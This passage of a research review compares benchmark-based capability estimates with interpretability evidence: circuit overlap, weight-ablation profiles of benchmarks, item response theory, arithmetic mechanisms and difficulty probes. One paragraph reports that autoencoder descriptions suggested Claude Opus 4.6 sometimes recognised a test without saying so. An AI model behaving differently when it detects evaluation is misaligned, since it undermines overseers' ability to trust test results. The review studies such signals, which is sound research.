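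| False beliefs and outdated photographs share a mechanism (Sahin and colleagues) | Attention heads | Transfer of activations, compared with random changes |
| Grading tasks share a mechanism (Feldhus and colleagues) | Components and connections | Ablation against random parts, and transfer between answer formats |

The claim that four domains have separate neurons holds up fairly well. Li and Subramani used two methods on smaller models and also found that neurons are specific to tasks. But their reuse figures were low, so it is unclear whether Han and colleagues' neurons take part in most of a task's problems or only some. Calculating reuse for the 46 tasks would show which is true.

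In the copying study, circuits from different draws of the same band had many different connections but worked almost equally well on each other's sequences, which is another reason to compare circuits by cross-task faithfulness rather than overlap. Hanna and colleagues' circuits recovered very little on other tasks, so phantom specialization is unlikely to explain the separation they found. Low transfer shows that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but they may still share something important, because two tasks can have a central step in common and need different connections to read the question or produce the answer.

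### How the choice of unit can create a disagreement

Suppose two tasks both use the same 20 components, each in a different layer. The circuits are identical if researchers compare them by component. But 20 components allow 190 connections from earlier layers to later ones, so two circuits of 50 connections each might share none. The tasks could also use different neurons within the same MLPs. Researchers could therefore report an overlap of 1 or 0 for the same model and tasks, depending on which unit they compare.

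Similarly, in the grading study's two largest models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, circuits for different tasks overlap less in their specific connections but still use largely the same components. A study that reports shared components and one that reports separate neurons may therefore both be right. To assess a claim about abilities, it is more useful to test how disabling the parts selected for one task affects another. The result also depends on the unit disabled, because disabling a whole MLP removes everything it contributes, including what the other task needs from it.

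Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are the right unit of analysis. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so features would have to be extracted before studying anything. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that the classic evidence for this was misread. In one type of image model, ordinary architecture improvements made 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, researchers could group neurons by what they do, and the neurons for "Alice" and "Bob" would then count as two instances of one function instead of as a failure to recur.

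### Less emphasis on complete explanations

Some of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team's main aim used to be to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it down into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change, including the need to investigate misbehaviour and the concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

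Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Such evidence could help explain a suspicious score. But a description, like a probe, can't show that the model uses the information.

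*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding of models is still worth pursuing, and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that meet stricter tests of faithfulness. Checking a capability estimate requires much less. Researchers only need to know which parts of the model several tests depend on, provided that they find the same parts with new examples and that disabling those parts lowers performance on those tests more than on unrelated ones.

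## What reasoning and mathematics scores draw on inside a model

*Benchmark Profiling* investigates which abilities well-known benchmarks depend on. Kim and colleagues chose ten abilities, looked for the weights behind each one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured how far scores on ten benchmarks fell when they removed those weights. If the benchmarks' usual labels are right, scores on a mathematics benchmark should fall most when the weights for quantitative reasoning are removed.

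### Ten abilities and the weights behind them

The team based the abilities on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Six are analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning. The others are commonsense and causal reasoning, understanding how people or things are related, recalling details from a passage (contextual recall), and recalling facts learned in training (long-term knowledge).

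OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of the ten abilities. A typical quantitative question is how many apples Alice has if she starts with 5, gives away 2 and buys 3. Ten volunteers, mostly young researchers, each labelled 50 questions by ability. They chose the intended label 92% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across abilities.

The team then scored every weight in the model for every ability:

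importance = |weight × gradient of the error with respect to that weight|

This estimates how much the model's error on the questions would change if the weight were zero. To get the gradients, the team trained a copy of the model on the questions and then discarded the copy. In the original model, they set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero, about 58 million of 5.6 billion. They had tried shares from 0.001% to 4.096% and considered this the smallest that gave a clear signal. They left the attention weights alone because removing the top 1.024% of all weights made the model's text incoherent.

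The Ability Impact Score is the share of a model's above-chance performance that disappears:

score = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (normal accuracy − chance accuracy)

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, shows how it works. The answers are numbers that the model has to write out, so chance accuracy is 0. Normal accuracy is 0.773. It falls to 0.742 without the quantitative weights and to 0.735 without the contextual recall weights:

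quantitative reasoning: (0.773 − 0.742) / 0.773 = 0.04

contextual recall: (0.773 − 0.735) / 0.773 = 0.05

On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the model lost about 50 correct answers when its ability to remember details of the text was removed, and about 41 when its quantitative reasoning was removed. This gap of nine is probably too small to show that the benchmark depends more on remembering details than on quantitative reasoning. It would be statistically significant only if the two damaged models got different results on no more than about 21 problems, and they probably differed on many more.

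The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper's full table of scores lists 0.060 and 0.072 for these two removals, not 0.04 and 0.05. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the accuracies imply scores of 0.24 and 0.33, but the table lists 0.070 and 0.088.

### Labels and measured abilities

Kim and colleagues conclude from the full table that most benchmarks depend on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels depend on different ones. They also conclude that programming benchmarks require the widest range of abilities, and that some abilities hurt performance, because removing them raises the score.

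Seven of the ten benchmarks have a label that clearly suggests one of the ten abilities. The table compares the score for that ability with the average for the other nine.

| Benchmark | Ability the label suggests | Its score | Average of the other nine | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative | 0.060 | 0.069 | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 0.026 | 0.044 | Inductive, 0.064 |
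| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 0.034 | 0.032 | Inductive, 0.041 |
| WinoGrande | Commonsense | 0.020 | 0.013 | Inductive, 0.034 |
| LogiQA | Deductive | 0.019 | 0.013 | Commonsense and temporal, 0.033 |
| Logical Deduction | Deductive | 0.068 | 0.042 | Quantitative, 0.069 |
| NQ-Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 0.068 | Spatial, 0.094 |

The ability that a benchmark's name suggests never ranks first, and on CommonsenseQA, commonsense ties for last. The team infers that the labels are misleading. But the removals may not isolate the abilities they are named after, in which case the scores are weak evidence about the benchmarks.

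A simple check would be to test the damaged models on the diagnostic questions. Removing the quantitative weights should lower accuracy on the quantitative questions more than on the other nine sets. The paper doesn't report this test, a comparison with random weights, or the overlap between the ten sets of weights. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only 0.005. The real sets could share far more, because all the questions are in English with four options, and the weights that handle this format could rank highly for every ability.

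The scores seem to reflect a large amount of general damage to the model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, every removal lowers performance by between 9% and 13%. The team concludes that programming draws on nearly all ten abilities, but the scores would look much the same if each removal made the model a little worse at everything. HumanEval, which also consists of short programming tasks, is better evidence that the sets of weights differ, because its scores range from 0.05 for deductive reasoning to 0.33 for understanding relationships. It is odd, though, that two such similar benchmarks have such different profiles.

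Zeroing adds to the uncertainty. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' study of theory of mind, zeroing control units did about three quarters as much damage as zeroing the selected ones. Random weights would be too weak a control here, because the importance formula favours large weights. The weights that rank highest for some unrelated text would be a fairer control.

The evidence that some abilities interfere with performance is very weak. The paper reports that removing long-term knowledge, relationships or quantitative reasoning raises LogiQA accuracy by one or two percentage points. But the lowest LogiQA score in its table is −0.0098. Since chance accuracy on LogiQA is 0.25, that score represents a gain of at most 0.7 points, even if the model's original accuracy were perfect. For WinoGrande, the limit is less than 0.1 points.

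Some of the questions may also be faulty. In the sample relationship question given to o4-mini, Alice is Bob's mother, Bob is Charlie's teacher, and the task is to identify who Alice is to Charlie. The answer marked correct is "His grandmother", although "Not related" is one of the options. The volunteers checked which ability each question needs, but this wouldn't necessarily reveal wrong answers.

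### Do three models agree?

The team repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each benchmark, they rescaled each model's ten scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared these profiles between pairs of models using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with nothing in common. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64. The team considers the profiles broadly consistent because every similarity was above 0.5.

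However, 0.5 is too low a bar. Suppose ten scores rise in equal steps from 0 to 1 for one model and fall from 1 to 0 in the same steps for another. The published formula gives these exactly opposite profiles a similarity of 0.64, the same as the team's mean. A rank correlation would have been easier to interpret, since it would be −1 for opposite profiles and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In one of the paper's examples, removing MLP weights seems to damage the model's ability to set up a word problem, but not its arithmetic. Charisma works 8 hours a day and walks for 5 minutes every hour, and the question is how many minutes she walks in 5 days. The intact model correctly answers 200. A model with MLP weights removed calculates 8 × 60 = 480, 480 × 5 = 2,400 and 2,400 × 5 = 12,000. Every multiplication is right, but the model has multiplied the wrong quantities. Researchers know much more about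 how models do arithmetic than about how they set up word problems.

### Thirty-five mathematical abilities

The most detailed behavioural estimates of mathematical ability come from *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). They fitted a version of IRT with 35 abilities to the answers of 41 models on three benchmarks: MMLU-MATH (748 questions), MMLU-Pro-MATH (1,351) and MATH500 (500). Twenty-two of the abilities are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or probability. The other 13 are cognitive, such as breaking a problem into parts or finding errors.

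A language model labelled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. For each ability k, the IRT model calculates

xₖ = qₖ × (aₖ − dₖ) × discrimination

where qₖ is 1 if the question requires the ability and 0 otherwise, aₖ is the tested model's ability, and dₖ is the question's difficulty. Suppose a question requires number operations and polynomials, both at difficulty 0.6, with a discrimination of 1. A model with abilities of 0.8 and 0.5 gets values of 0.2 and −0.1, and 0 for the other 33 abilities. A small neural network turns the 35 values into a probability of success. The team allowed it no negative weights, so a higher ability can never lower the prediction.

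To validate the estimates, Zhang and colleagues correlated each ability with accuracy on the questions that require it. Eighteen abilities had correlations above 0.7 on at least two benchmarks. This is a weak test, because the estimates come from the same answers as the accuracies. Comparing estimates from different benchmarks is more informative. Nineteen abilities had more than ten questions in each of the three benchmarks, and for 14 of those, the estimates from every pair of benchmarks correlated above 0.5.

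These results establish some convergent validity but not discriminant validity. The sample runs from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, so the stronger models probably score higher on nearly every ability. If so, estimates of algebra ability from one benchmark would correlate well with estimates of geometry ability from another. The paper doesn't report such correlations.

The team also used new questions' ability labels to predict whether a model would answer them correctly. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. AUC was 0.80–0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77–0.86 between benchmarks, compared with 0.50 for standard IRT. But the team gave all new questions the same difficulty and discrimination, so standard IRT made the same prediction for every question, which guarantees an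 AUC of 0.50. A stricter baseline would use the average success rate of all models on questions with the same labels. Without that comparison, the results don't rule out that the predictions work mainly because some topics are harder for every model.

"Operations of numbers", meaning calculation with integers, fractions and decimals, is the ability closest to arithmetic. It applies to 45% of the questions in MMLU-MATH and about a quarter of those in the other two benchmarks. "Procedure execution", which means carrying out computational steps accurately, sounds just as relevant, but no question in any of the three benchmarks has that label, so no evidence supports an estimate of that ability.

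### Two accounts of addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers that each model reads as single tokens.

When Llama3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to achieve most of the model's arithmetic performance. Each responds to a simple pattern, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range.

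Suppose that when a model adds 47 and 36, one neuron promotes answers from 60 to 90, another promotes answers from 80 to 110, and a third promotes answers ending in 3. The only answer all three promote is 83. The neurons produce the sum together, without steps resembling the method taught at school.

The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. Disabling the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching sums from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Disabling neurons for several patterns that apply to the same sum had a much larger effect than disabling the same number of neurons for patterns that don't apply. This comparison is demanding because the control neurons, unlike random ones, also matter for arithmetic.

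In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that models add numbers by adding angles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with numbers from 0 to 99. On their account a model stores a number a as its position on a line and on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This shape is called a helix. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 moves a number a tenth of a turn, so 7, 17 and 47 are at the same point. The table shows 47 + 36 as fractions of a turn.

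| Period | 47 | 36 | Sum | What it reveals about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 7/10 | 6/10 | 13/10, the same as 3/10 | It ends in 3 |
| 100 | 47/100 | 36/100 | 83/100 | It is about 83 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing GPT-J's activations for the first number with a fitted helix. In prompts where the first number had been changed, this raised the raw score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step where the model combines the two angles. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may use additional methods.

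The heuristic and trigonometric accounts overlap. A neuron that favours answers ending in 3 is a heuristic, but it is also a way to read the circle with period 10. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into separate groups, each of which calculates the sum for one period. These neurons could also be described either way.

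### Which sums go wrong

If models added column by column, sums with a carry would be harder, and forgetting the carry in 47 + 36 would give 73. The trigonometric account involves no carrying, because the model adds on each circle separately. If the last digit is clear but the position on the circle with period 100 is imprecise, the model would most easily confuse 83 with 73 or 93. The heuristic account allows the same mistakes. In the earlier example, 73 would be nearly as strong a candidate as 83 if the neuron for 80 to 110 responded too weakly.

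GPT-J's mistakes fit both accounts better than they fit column addition. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. A forgotten carry can't explain the answers that are too high. It doesn't explain the low ones either, because last digits that add up to more than 10 were not significantly more common in those sums than in others. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model goes wrong when it turns the helix into an answer. Its scores for possible answers tend to repeat every 10 numbers and to be higher for smaller numbers.

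Neither account can yet reliably predict which individual sums a model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failures had more matching heuristics on average, contrary to one explanation the researchers had considered, that failures have too few. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was only slightly lower for the failures.

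*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network that learned to carry. It was trained only on multiplication in a suitable format, and it represents the carried digits explicitly. The paper suggests that large pretrained models don't do this because their training data never required it. If models use different methods, different sums will be hard for different models. IRT assigns each question a single difficulty for all models, so it would be a poor fit for a test made up of such sums.

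### Word problems, code and months

Benchmarks rarely contain bare sums, so it matters whether a model uses the same neurons when a calculation is phrased differently. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the important neurons for each format separately and found a small set common to all three. Within the later MLPs, these shared neurons were necessary and sufficient for the calculations.

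Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% for addition and subtraction. They conclude that failures in one format come from wrong activations in shared neurons, not from separate circuits. The repair shows that these neurons can deliver the answer in any format. But it doesn't show why the model failed, because the copied activations already contained the answer. The model may have misread the word problem much earlier, as in the example of Charisma's walks.

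Feucht and colleagues found shared neurons across a wider range of tasks. When asked what month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months. It uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. When the team copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

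This study also explains some of the model's failures. For offsets of up to a year, the model answers 82% of month questions correctly, and most of its mistakes occur when the count passes December. The team copied activations from month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model gave the correct total, which is 30 for the October question. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. An IRT analysis that labelled such questions only as number operations would wrongly attribute these failures to poor arithmetic.

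### Setting the estimates beside the neurons

The internal evidence partly supports treating number operations as one ability. The same neurons take part across formats, and Kisako and colleagues found that circuits for calculation are largely separate from those for grammar. Any two of the four operations also share, on average, about 70% of their important neurons (an overlap of 0.54), although Nikankin and colleagues emphasise the differences. Within an operation, however, disabling one heuristic harms some sums much more than others, so the ability has many parts.

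A collection of heuristics can still cause differences in scores, as the causal account of validity requires. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in all four models they studied. Yet with numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right and GPT-J only 23%. Having heuristics can't explain the gap, but having stronger or more precise ones might. To test this, researchers could measure how strongly the heuristic neurons push towards correct answers in many models and compare that with the models' estimated abilities. No published study appears to have done so.

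The samples overlap only partly. GPT-J and Pythia, which provide the best evidence for the trigonometric account, are not among the 41 models in the IRT study. Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B are included, but the published tables don't list their estimated abilities. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the most promising model for a comparison, because it appears in both the IRT study and *Benchmark Profiling*, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in this model that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum.

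The internal findings may not hold for many of the other models. Most of these studies used numbers that fit in a single token, but the Qwen and Gemma models, which make up 23 of the 41, split numbers into separate digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic number representations in all the language models it examined, but in models trained only on addition, how numbers were split into tokens determined whether they appeared.

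Benchmarks also often let models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), small models' final answers to arithmetic problems depend heavily on copying a number from the text they have just written. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, copying still mattered but was more selective. A wrong answer may therefore come from an earlier mistake in the written reasoning, or from copying the wrong number, even if the neurons for addition work well.

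*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) offers a better design for connecting evidence from behaviour with evidence from internals. It takes several possible explanations of how a model compares quantities, including the correct rule and simpler heuristics, and tests how well each predicts the model's answers, then the effect of changing its activations. A similar study of addition would give the same sums to many models and compare column addition, heuristics and trigonometry on both tests.

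## Question difficulty: item response theory against probes

IRT assumes that each question has a single difficulty, which is a strong assumption in arithmetic and in other subjects too. In the 2PL, if every discrimination is positive, a test taker with higher ability is more likely to answer any given question correctly. If all discriminations are also equal, as in the simpler Rasch model, a question that is harder than another for one test taker is harder for all of them.

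Psychometricians check this assumption by comparing groups of people. If two groups have the same ability but different chances of success on a question, the question shows differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks available in several languages. Researchers can also check the assumption by probing a model's internals for how hard a question is for people or for the model itself.

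### A shared scale that misorders the questions

Suppose two models each attempt an algebra question and a geometry question many times.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Success rate of model B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Rasch prediction for both models | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Because the averages are equal, the Rasch model gives both models the same ability, say 0. The best-fitting difficulties are then −0.85 for algebra and −0.41 for geometry. On this shared scale the algebra question is easier, which is right for model A and wrong for model B.

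Neither model is better on both questions, so the 2PL can fit all four success rates only by giving one question a negative discrimination. A higher ability then means a lower chance of success on that question.

Test results suggest that people and language models differ in what they find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four exams for which real students' results were known. The resulting question difficulties correlated with those for students at 0.13 on medical licensing questions, 0.30 and 0.31 on two reading tests, and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. The medical correlation is low partly because at least 90% of the models solved three quarters of those questions, so their answers give little basis for ranking the questions by difficulty.

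*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used answers from more than 4,000 models per benchmark and also found mostly weak correlations. But many of its measures of human difficulty were indirect, such as school grade or answer length.

### Probing 60 models for difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained difficulty probes on 60 model variants with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used questions from Easy2Hard-Bench, where every question has a difficulty score. The scores come from human results for competition mathematics (AMC) and programming contests (Codeforces), and from language models' results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

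The researchers gave each model 500 questions per set and recorded its activations after the question, before it had written anything. They trained a linear probe on 80% of the questions to predict the difficulty score from these activations and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. They scored the probe by rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts the questions in exactly the right order. The table gives results for each model's best layer and token position.

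| Question set | Source of the difficulty scores | Best model | Worst model | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | People | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.045 |
| Codeforces | People | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.066 |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.020 |

The scaling exponent α comes from a formula for how far the correlation ρ falls short of 1 in a model with N parameters:

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α)

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten shrinks the shortfall by about 10% for AMC, 14% for Codeforces and 5% for GSM8K. For a model with a correlation of 0.84 on AMC, that would raise the correlation only to about 0.86. The lowest correlation on AMC is still 0.82, from a coding model with half a billion parameters. That model presumably can't solve many competition problems, so recognising a hard problem seems to take much less ability than solving it.

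Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for people better than difficulty for language models. The comparison is confounded because the human difficulty scores are for competition problems, while the model difficulty scores are for grade-school problems (GSM8K), which may vary less in difficulty. The GSM8K scores also partly reflect human judgements. According to Kordi and colleagues, the creators of the collection selected the language models whose difficulty rankings best matched those judgements.

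### Does the difficulty signal do anything?

Lugoloobi and Russell also tried steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by adding the probe's direction to its activations as it generated answers to 500 mathematics problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of difficulty, with the largest gains at the greatest strength they tried. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems.

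The gain from steering could come from breaking repetitive loops and may have little to do with difficulty. In the published example, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it reaches the length limit, while the steered model writes a short solution with some Python code. The researchers steered only this one small model and report no comparison with a random direction.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, did include random controls. They found attention heads in the last layer that respond differently to easy and hard mathematics problems, then weakened some and strengthened others to make hard problems look easier. A probe's estimate of difficulty from the activations changed as intended, but they had used the same probe to choose the heads.

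When a separately trained probe measured the effect, changing the selected heads lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.65 in a DeepSeek model and 0.27 in a Llama model, while changing random heads had almost no effect. But in Qwen, changing random heads lowered it by 0.37, more than the 0.14 from changing the selected heads. The evidence that the activations contain information about difficulty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that models use it.

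### Human difficulty and the model's own success

In a later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) remove the main confound by using one set of questions for both kinds of difficulty. They recorded how often each model succeeded on each AMC question, over 50 attempts per question for two Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort. They then trained probes on activations from before the answer begins, using 640 questions, with 160 more for choosing settings and 2,975 for testing.

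As baselines, they predicted the same quantities from the question's text alone. One baseline uses only the question's length in words. The other, TF-IDF, counts how often each word occurs and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

| Rank correlation | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium effort | GPT-OSS, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
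| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success: word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Probes still predict human difficulty better than the model's own success on the same questions. But much of a question's difficulty for humans can be predicted from its vocabulary. A problem that mentions logarithms is probably harder for school students than one that mentions marbles, and a probe could score well by detecting such words. Activations improve on the correlation from word counts by slightly more for the model's own success (0.15 to 0.19) than for human difficulty (0.09 to 0.15).

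The two probes also pick up different information. For GPT-OSS, the difficulty predicted by the success probe has a correlation with human difficulty of about 0.65 at low effort and about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the success probe is better than the human difficulty score at predicting whether the model's most common answer in five attempts will be right.

That makes the signal specific to language models, but not necessarily to the model being probed. A probe on one model's activations might predict another model's success just as well, which would mean the activations contain general information about which questions are hard for language models. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report testing this. The result would be directly relevant to IRT, because a question can have a common difficulty for all language models only if roughly the same questions are hard for each of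 them.

Models' own difficulty ratings seem to contain little of this information. Li and colleagues had their 21 models rate the difficulty of exam questions and checked whether each model gave higher ratings to the questions it got wrong. The average AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Probes on GPT-OSS reached 0.69 to 0.79 on AMC questions. The comparison is rough, because the models and questions differ and the researchers trained the probes on the models' past successes and failures.

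### Longer reasoning and the ceiling

As GPT-OSS moves from low to high reasoning effort, the share of AMC questions it answers correctly by majority vote rises from 60% to 84%, but the success probe's correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.40. The human-difficulty probe's correlation hardly changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning changes what difficulty means for the model and makes its chance of success harder to read from its internals.

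Part of this decline would occur even if people and models shared one difficulty scale. Under the Rasch model, a test taker with an ability of 3 has a 0.99 probability of passing a question of difficulty −2 and a 0.95 probability of passing one of difficulty 0. If it tried each question five times, it would have about a three in four chance of getting all ten attempts right. The two questions would then appear equally easy, and no probe could learn from those results which is harder.

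The baselines fit this explanation. The correlation for word counts also falls at high effort, from 0.42 to 0.25, even though the questions are the same. Success at high effort is evidently harder to predict from any source. Testing harder questions, with more attempts at each, would show how much of the divergence remains.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that GPT-OSS writes more on questions that people find hard, including ones it can solve. They take this to mean that the length of its reasoning reflects human difficulty and not the model's risk of failure. But in the same data, longer answers go with lower success rates, especially at higher effort, so length seems to reflect both human difficulty and the model's risk of failure.

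The probes confirm that activations contain information about question difficulty as IRT measures it in people. Together with the weak correlations between students' and models' results, they also make it doubtful that one difficulty scale can work for both people and models. The evidence against a common scale for all language models is weaker, because the probes compare each model with people, not with other models. Testing for differential item functioning between model families would show whether models of equal ability from different families are equally likely to answer a given question correctly.

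### Choosing a model by probe or by IRT

The 2026 study also compares probes with IRT on a practical task, sending each question to whichever of five model settings best balances expected accuracy and cost. The probe method uses each model's own predicted chance of success. The IRT method estimates several abilities for each model and predicts the difficulty of a question from its text.

| Test | IRT: accuracy | IRT: cost | Probes: accuracy | Probes: cost |
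|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.0% | $38.60 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| GSM8K | 94.1% | $2.01 | 94.1% | $0.43 |
| AIME 2025 | 80.0% | $0.95 | 86.7% | $0.86 |

At similar accuracy, the probe method is much cheaper on the two larger tests. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the difference is two problems. The IRT method sent 94% of the MATH questions to the most expensive setting, but the study reports only one balance of accuracy and cost for it, and a different balance might have narrowed the gap. The result supports using probes to predict success on new questions, but it can't show that the IRT difficulties are wrong, because the method may have estimated them poorly from the text.

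### Dropping the single scale

Researchers can also relax the assumption without looking inside any model. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, represent every model and every question as a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction and a length. With M for the model's vector and Q for the question's, the probability of success is

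P = σ(M·Q / ‖Q‖ − ‖Q‖)

The first term is the model's ability on the question, measured by how far the model's vector extends in the question's direction. The question's difficulty is the length of its vector, ‖Q‖. A model's ability can therefore be high on one question and low on another.

This fits the two models in the earlier example. Let the algebra question be (1, 0), the geometry question (0, 1), model A (3.2, 0.6) and model B (1.0, 2.4). Model A then has success rates of σ(2.2) = 0.90 on the algebra question and σ(−0.4) = 0.40 on the geometry question, and model B has σ(0) = 0.50 and σ(1.4) = 0.80, as in the table.

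Both questions now have a length of 1, so they are equally difficult, but this choice of length is arbitrary. The predictions would be the same if algebra had a length of 2 and the models' first numbers were 4.2 and 2.0, so the four success rates can't determine which question is harder overall. The team limits this freedom by calculating each question's vector from its text, so that similar questions get similar vectors.

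Across 112 models and ten benchmarks, the method predicts with about 75% accuracy whether a model will answer a question correctly. It drops the assumption that one ability applies to all questions, but still gives each question a single difficulty, the length of its vector. In 73–77% of comparisons, a question that a model gets wrong has a longer vector than one it gets right.

The vectors don't always carry over to a new kind of test. When the team left out PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, and then predicted results on it, accuracy with one of the two text encoders they tried fell from 80% to 27%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

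The study's arguments against ordinary IRT are less convincing than its method. One argument is that stronger models often miss questions that weaker ones solve, but IRT predicts this too. If a weaker model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and a stronger one has an 80% chance, the stronger model will miss about a fifth of the questions that the weaker one gets right.

The team also fitted a 2PL to 3,000 questions and reports that it predicts near-unanimous results on 49% of them, although the models were unanimous on only 2.7%. The reported count of 1,275 questions is 42.5% of the total, not 49%. If these predictions are probabilities close to 0 or 1, the fit has gone wrong, because a flat curve at each question's average success rate, which the 2PL allows, would match the data better.

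The many negative discriminations in the fit are better evidence, because the two-model example would produce them. But some could come from wrong answer keys, since stronger models are more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

### Two difficulties per question

Another alternative gives each question more than one difficulty, and in this case researchers have also probed for the results. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed 1,040 questions from eight planning tasks. The model that fitted best, by two standard criteria, multiplies two probabilities, like a measurement layout:

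P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

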